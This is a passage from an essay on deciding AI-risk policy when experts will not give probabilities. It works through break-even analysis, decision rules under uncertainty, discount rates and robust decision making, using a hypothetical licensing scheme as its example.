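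Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, and L the damage it would do in dollars. A policy costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk, so the probability falls to (1 − f) × p. The expected damage falls from p × L to (1 − f) × p × L, which saves f × p × L. The policy is worth its cost if that saving is more than C, and the two are equal when

break-even probability = C / (f × L)

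Suppose a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, and a licensing scheme for the most powerful AI models would remove a fifth of the risk. Both figures are invented. A fifth of $50 trillion is $10 trillion, so the scheme breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.2% when it costs $20 billion, or 5% when it costs $500 billion.

The panel's median is between 0.75% and 7.5%, once the ranges from G, H and I are included and J is entered as 0–100%. At a cost of $20 billion, the scheme is worthwhile throughout that range, because it saves an expected $75 billion at the bottom and $750 billion at the top. The minister can go ahead without pressing anyone for a better number. At a cost of $500 billion, the scheme's expected net effect ranges from a loss of $425 billion to a gain of $250 billion, so the panel's median doesn't show whether it is worthwhile.

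Officials can use the same method for other missing quantities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a regulation that costs $105 million a year and makes rivers cleaner. Officials only need to decide whether the cleaner rivers are worth at least $105 million a year, not exactly how much they are worth.

### Choosing when the break-even point is inside the range

To compare decision rules for the $500 billion scheme, suppose the minister's beliefs are a credal set from 0.75% to 7.5%. This assumes that the median is the right summary of the panel, although the mean would give a higher range. It also treats J's silence as if it were part of the minister's uncertainty about AI. Without J, the median's range is 1–5%, and the scheme could at best break even. A real minister should notice that before going any further, but the wider range is useful here because the decision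 rules give different answers for it.

The expected losses, including the cost of the scheme, are as follows:

| Probability if the government does nothing | Loss without the scheme | Loss with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | $0.375 trillion | $0.80 trillion |
| 5% | $2.50 trillion | $2.50 trillion |
| 7.5% | $3.75 trillion | $3.50 trillion |

Write loss(a, p) for the expected loss from option a at probability p, and P for the set of probabilities in the range. The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest:

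minimise, over a, the maximum over p in P of loss(a, p)

The statistician Abraham Wald developed rules of this type in the 1940s, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler extended them to sets of probabilities in 1989. Both options do worst at 7.5%, where the scheme loses $3.50 trillion and doing nothing loses $3.75 trillion, so the minister adopts the scheme. The main objection is that only the top of the range affects the decision. The minister would decide the same way if every expert agreed on 7.5%, or if most of them thought the risk was one in a million and the range still reached 7.5%.

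Another of the early decision theorists, Leonard Savage, proposed looking at regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available at that probability:

minimise, over a, the maximum over p in P of [loss(a, p) − the smallest loss available at p]

The minister's maximum regret is $425 billion wasted if she adopts the scheme and the probability is 0.75%, compared with $250 billion if she does nothing and the probability is 7.5%. This rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so she rejects the scheme.

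The trouble with regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the minister could also impose a moratorium on AI development that costs $1.7 trillion and removes 60% of the risk. At 7.5% it has the smallest expected loss, $3.2 trillion, so the greatest regret from doing nothing rises to $550 billion. The scheme's greatest regret is still $425 billion, and the moratorium's is nearly $1.5 trillion. The minister now adopts the scheme she had rejected, because of a moratorium she has no intention of imposing. (Under the worst-case rule, she would impose it.)

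Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is more permissive. An option is allowed if it is the best one for at least one probability in the set:

a is permitted if, for some p in P, loss(a, p) ≤ loss(b, p) for every option b

The scheme is best if the probability is above 5% and doing nothing is best if it is below, so the minister may do either. This accurately describes what the evidence supports but doesn't help her decide. Levi thought people should then use other considerations to choose among the permitted options. If departments use different considerations, their decisions can be collectively foolish in the way Elga warned about.

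E-admissibility can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a minister can do nothing, adopt the licensing scheme, or adopt a voluntary code that would cost $280 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. Doing nothing is better than the code if the probability is below 5.6%, and the scheme is better than the code if it is above 4.4%. The code is therefore not the best option at any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. But the code's greatest regret is about $243 billion, slightly less than that of either alternative, so a minister who wanted to minimize the greatest regret would choose it.

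The remaining rule mixes the worst and best cases. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested it in 1951, and the law professor Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, discusses a version of it as an alternative to break-even analysis. The minister gives the worst expected loss a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and the best a weight of 1 − α:

minimise, over a, α × (largest loss(a, p) in P) + (1 − α) × (smallest loss(a, p) in P)

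The scheme is $0.25 trillion better in the worst case and $0.425 trillion worse in the best. If α is the weight she puts on the worst case, she adopts the scheme when 0.25α exceeds 0.425(1 − α), which means α must be above about 0.63. Farber calls this weight "clearly crucial", but she can't determine from the evidence whether it should be 0.6 or 0.7.

For a yes-or-no decision like this one, three of the rules amount to choosing a single number from the range and doing an ordinary calculation with it. The worst-case rule uses 7.5%. Minimising regret uses the midpoint, about 4.1%. The weighted mix uses a number that depends on the weight, and a weight of 0.63 gives 5%. A minister who refuses to turn G's 1–30% into a single number, and then applies one of these rules to the panel, has still picked a number. However, she has picked it openly and for policy reasons, and nobody will attribute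 it to G.

Some economists weight each probability in the range by how likely it is to be the right one. In a model by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, which Farber also describes, the decision-maker supplies these weights and says how much she dislikes not knowing which probability is right. But as Farber notes, people who are deeply uncertain, as G was, may be unable to supply the weights.

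### What a range of 0–100% does

Suppose the whole panel had answered like J, and an official entered 0–100% as the minister's belief. Under the worst-case rule, the minister would compare a loss of $50 trillion without the scheme to $40.5 trillion with it. She would pay for the scheme, and for any other policy that removed a fifth of the risk for less than $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American GDP. She would pay up to $5 trillion for the same reduction if she minimised regret, and up to $6.3 trillion if she put a weight of 0.63 on the worst case. Under E-admissibility, she could adopt or reject any such policy costing less than $10 trillion.

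These are enormous sums to spend because ten experts declined to give a probability. The calculation would be the same for an alien invasion if a panel gave no probability for one and someone assumed it would do as much damage. A minister who has no information about the probability should admit that none of these rules will give her a sensible answer, and go back to the experts with easier questions.

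The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, discusses cases where people can't assign probabilities in "Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context" (2023). He thinks this kind of uncertainty is real, though many economists disagree, and mentions AI as a possible example. He understands why people facing it want to eliminate the worst case, but sees serious problems if doing so would be very costly, give up huge benefits, or create new dangers.

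The last of these problems can reverse the result of the worst-case rule. Suppose the minister takes seriously Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions could backfire, and thinks the licensing scheme might cut the risk by as much as a fifth or raise it by as much as a tenth. If the risk starts at 7.5%, the worst case with the scheme is 8.25%, and the expected loss is $4.6 trillion including the scheme's cost. The expected loss from doing nothing is $3.75 trillion, so the cautious minister rejects the scheme. Whether preparing for the worst favours regulation therefore depends on whether the minister considers how the regulation itself might go wrong.

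### What governments tell their analysts to do

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump told the budget office to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one. Cordes confirms that the 2003 version is in use again in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

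The 2003 circular lets agencies proceed when experts refuse to give probabilities. It recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify an important benefit or cost. For regulations with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year, agencies are supposed to analyse uncertainty formally, and they may ask experts for their judgements where data are missing. If the science is too uncertain for this, an agency can describe several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The circular doesn't specify which of the decision rules above the agency should then use.

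British officials use the Treasury's Green Book, in which the equivalent of a break-even point is a "switching value", the value an assumption would have to reach to change the recommendation. An official could report the licensing scheme's switching value as 5% and list where each expert stands relative to it. E and F are above it; A, B and C are below it; D is on it; H is on or below it; and G and I have ranges that span it.

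Both governments also tell analysts to discount future costs and benefits, which can matter more than anything the panel says. So far the damage has counted in full, whenever it happens. Suppose instead that it would happen in 20 years, while the government pays the $500 billion now:

| Annual discount rate | Value today of $50 trillion of damage | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 circular, higher rate) | $12.9 trillion | 19% |
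| 3.5% (Green Book, standard rate) | $25.1 trillion | 9.9% |
| 3% (2003 circular, lower rate) | $27.7 trillion | 9.0% |
| 2% (2023 circular, since revoked) | $33.6 trillion | 7.4% |

The top of the panel's range is 7.5%, so the scheme fails at every rate except the one the White House abolished, where it barely passes. Cordes, who reviewed a draft of the 2023 circular, thought its proposed rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested 3%, with alternatives from 2% to 4% or 5%. An analyst who considers the range in the probability should therefore also consider the range in the discount rate. The guidance does allow lower rates in some cases. The 2003 circular lets agencies also test one when a rule affects future generations, and the Green Book has a rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life, which would lower the break-even probability to 6.7%.

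The Green Book's 3.5% discount rate also contains a probability. Cordes breaks the rate down into 2% for expected economic growth and 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner. The Treasury says that 1 percentage point of that 1.5% allows for catastrophes that would wipe out or radically change a policy's benefits. British officials have therefore been using a figure of 1% a year for unspecified disasters without consulting a panel of experts.

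### How far to trust a break-even calculation

Sunstein has argued for using break-even analysis much more. According to Farber, the budget office treats it as one of several aids, whereas Sunstein would let it decide nearly every case in which officials can't fully quantify costs and benefits. Sunstein considers it most useful when an agency can put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. The licensing scheme at $20 billion is an example, because the lower bound on the median is enough to justify it.

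Farber doubts that those bounds deserve so much trust. Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to make a single estimate, and he sees no reason to expect their highest and lowest estimates to be reliable then. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may start to treat a small risk as no risk. Colleagues who agree with each other may never discuss the worst outcomes. His examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown.

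He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point, since there may be a small chance that the harm is far above it. The panel has a similar problem. Of the six experts who gave numbers, only two put the risk above 5%, so a minister who followed the majority would reject the $500 billion scheme. But the mean of the six is 6.3%, because F's answer is four times the break-even probability, and a minister who used the mean would adopt it. If F might be right, the minister should consider how high F's answer is, as well as how many experts are above 5%.

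One of Farber's suggested remedies is to ask a broad group of outside experts for probabilities, which helps against groupthink inside an agency. The ministry has done this, but asking doesn't help when an expert has no probability to give. Another remedy is to limit the chance of a specified disaster, whatever that costs, though someone still has to choose the limit. If the limit were 1%, the licensing scheme wouldn't be enough, because it only cuts the risk from 7.5% to 6%.

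Break-even analysis can also make officials forget that they have more than two options. When the US Department of Justice proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons, the benefits exceeded the break-even point so easily that several commentators asked for stricter standards. The department refused, on grounds that Farber finds dubious. The same mistake can also favour drastic policies. The AI moratorium is better than doing nothing if the risk is above about 5.7%, but better than the licensing scheme only if the risk is above 6%. At 5.8%, the moratorium would pass a break-even test against doing nothing, even though licensing would be the better choice.

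### Jones on how much to spend

The $50 trillion in the example is low if an AI catastrophe means human extinction. American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at around $10 million per life saved, which economists call the value of a statistical life. At that value, $50 trillion equals 5 million deaths. Valuing the lives of everyone in the United States this way gives about $3,400 trillion, and the $500 billion scheme would then break even at a probability of 0.07%, a tenth of the bottom of the median's range.

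The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this sort of valuation in "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025). If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over the next two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be worthwhile, provided the spending worked. By comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

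Jones then builds a model in which spending on safety reduces the risk. Under most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is worthwhile even if people care nothing about future generations.

We can express roughly the same result as a break-even probability. In 2024, 1% of American GDP was about $860 per person, or $8,600 over ten years. At $10 million per life, cutting a person's chance of death by about 0.09 percentage points is worth that much. If the money removed a fifth of the extinction risk, it would break even at a risk of about 0.4%, which is also below the median's entire range.

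The weakest assumption in this analysis is that the money would work. Nobody has much evidence about how much another billion dollars of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction, and if it wouldn't reduce it at all, the money shouldn't be spent. The $10 million figure is also unreliable at this scale. As Farber points out, it comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, so we can't treat it as the price of avoiding certain death. A 1% risk of extinction is far from certain death, but it is perhaps a hundred times the yearly risk of death in many of those jobs.

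Policies that slow AI down also delay any benefits AI would bring, and Jones's spending figures don't include that loss. In an earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), he asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for 10% annual growth. In one version of the model, the acceptable risk is about one in three. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, it drops to a few percent. The two versions differ only in how they value being very rich, and experts on AI can't settle that question.

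Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk probabilities do the most damage in cost-benefit analysis. Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. As the loss L grows without limit, the break-even probability falls to zero, and any policy that might help becomes worthwhile for anyone who says the risk is "not zero". Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. They add that even without infinities, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify draconian measures. They think it would be "incredibly unwise" to act on such poorly supported numbers.

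The point about infinities is right, and Jones avoids the problem by counting only people alive today. The other point is less convincing. If a 1% risk would justify an expensive policy and nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, rejecting the policy is also a decision made on very little evidence.

### When experts won't estimate the damage or the effect

So far, everyone has been willing to say what a catastrophe would cost and how much of the risk the scheme would remove. An expert who refuses to give a probability may well refuse to answer those questions too. She might think it makes no sense to put a price on the end of civilisation, or that nobody can know what a licensing scheme would do to companies that don't yet exist. These refusals can matter just as much. Here is the break-even probability for the $500 billion scheme under different assumptions:

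| Share of the risk removed | Damage of $10 trillion | Damage of $50 trillion | Damage of $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The panel's median range spans a factor of ten, but the break-even probabilities in the table span a factor of 160. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the scheme isn't worthwhile at any probability in the panel's median range. If it would do $200 trillion of damage and the scheme would remove 40% of the risk, the scheme is worthwhile at every probability in that range.

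The ministry can rearrange the formula to find how much of the risk the scheme must remove to justify its cost. If the scheme costs $20 billion and the damage is $50 trillion, it must remove 5.3% of the risk at the bottom of the median's range, and only 0.5% at the top. An expert who won't estimate the effect might still be confident that the scheme would remove more than a twentieth of the risk. If the scheme costs $500 billion, it must remove 13% of the risk at the top of the range, and 133% at the bottom, which is impossible.

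Combining separate ranges can also give the wrong answer, because an expert's beliefs about the risk and the policy may be connected. Someone who thinks AI is nearly impossible to control will probably think that the risk is high and that licensing won't help much. Suppose an expert believes either that the risk is 7.5% and the scheme would remove 5% of it, or that the risk is 0.75% and the scheme would remove 40% of it. The expected saving is $188 billion in the first case and $150 billion in the second, both less than the scheme's $500 billion cost. An analyst who received only the two ranges, 0.75–7.5% and 5–40%, might combine the two highest figures and calculate a saving of $1.5 trillion. The ministry should ask experts directly how many percentage points the scheme would take off the risk.

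### Looking for the conditions under which a policy fails

When much is unknown, some analysts prefer to start with a policy and find out what would make it fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out this approach, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Mengesha (2026) recommends it for AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. He thinks the usual method of predicting and then acting leads either to gridlock, when people can't agree on the forecast, or to plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

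The analyst first lists the possible policies, the uncertain quantities and the results that would count as failure. A computer then works out how each policy would do in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities, without assigning them probabilities. The analyst looks for what the failures have in common. When RAND researchers tested a southern California water agency's plan this way, the plan tended to do badly if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Officials could then consider whether that combination was likely enough to worry about and whether to change the plan.

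A miniature version for the licensing scheme could combine the nine cells of the table above with three probabilities of catastrophe, 0.75%, 3% and 7.5%. That makes 27 possible futures, and if the scheme costs $500 billion, it is worthwhile in nine of them. It fails in all nine futures where a catastrophe would do only $10 trillion of damage, and whenever the damage is $50 trillion and the scheme removes only 5% of the risk. The minister can ask the panel about those conditions. J won't answer questions about the probability of a catastrophe, but another refuser, such as G, may know whether companies could easily avoid the scheme by moving abroad.

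The nine successes depend on which values the analyst put into the table, and adding a column for $500 trillion of damage would add more. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the scheme has a one-in-three chance of success. Counting the IPCC's emissions scenarios leads to the same mistake.

Analysts also use the method to improve a policy. For example, the ministry could spend $50 billion on preparing the scheme and the other $450 billion only if tests over the next two years showed that the risk was near the top of the range. If the tests were reliable and the delay did no harm, the ministry would waste only $50 billion at a risk of 0.75%, and at 7.5% it would do as well as if it had adopted the scheme at once. The greatest regret would fall from $250 billion to $50 billion. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI, because a dangerous model might behave well in tests and two years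 is a long time in this field.

Mengesha and colleagues tried a related approach on AI emergencies. They compared several strategies a government might follow, such as choosing only capabilities that help without backfiring, or preparing only for the most severe scenarios. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most strategies. If that holds up, ministers could start work on these two before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a strategy that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability.

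The ranking is tentative because the researchers have rated so few capabilities. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it helps, which in practice gives every scenario the same weight. A different set of scenarios could therefore produce a different ranking, even if nobody's opinion of the risk had changed. The ratings also don't include prices, so ministers would still need a break-even calculation before buying a capability.

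### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of AI risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is ...". In their later essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they favour reducing uncertainty about AI and making society more resilient, for instance by improving its defences against cyberattacks.

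If a policy has other benefits worth B, its break-even probability falls to (C − B) / (f × L). Suppose the $20 billion version of the licensing scheme also prevented $25 billion of ordinary fraud and cybercrime. It would be worth adopting even if the chance of catastrophe were zero, so the ministry wouldn't need a probability from anyone. The ministry could also justify the scheme to people who think AI catastrophe is science fiction, which deals with Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs.

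Aryeh Englander, the reader who had said that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, liked this advice but asked whether such policies shouldn't also be beneficial on balance if the risk is high. A policy that reduces the risk automatically meets this condition, because if it is worthwhile when the risk is zero, it is worth even more when the risk is 20%. But some policies that look good when the risk is negligible would make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a subsidy for developing AI faster would bring $100 billion of net benefits but increase the risk by a twentieth. If the risk is p, the increase would do p × 0.05 × $50 trillion of expected damage, so the subsidy is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4%. That threshold is well inside the panel's range, so an official who checked only that the subsidy was worthwhile at zero risk would miss that it could do more harm than good.

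Englander's question also applies to policies a government doesn't adopt. A government that adopted only policies worth having at zero risk would choose as if it were certain there was no risk, except that it might also avoid policies that looked dangerous at the top of the range. It would never pay $500 billion for the licensing scheme, whatever the experts said. If F's 20% is right, rejecting the scheme costs an expected $1.5 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for deciding what to do first, but as a complete policy it would treat every refusal on the panel as an answer of 0%.

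Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions is a defensible political principle, and someone could hold it while believing the risk is 20%. But the argument for it has to rest on freedom and legitimacy, not on the experts' uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and many people who are more worried than they are could agree with that. The ministry could now adopt the policies whose benefits would exceed their costs even if the risk were zero, check that none of them would be harmful if it were 20%, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to pay for the rest.
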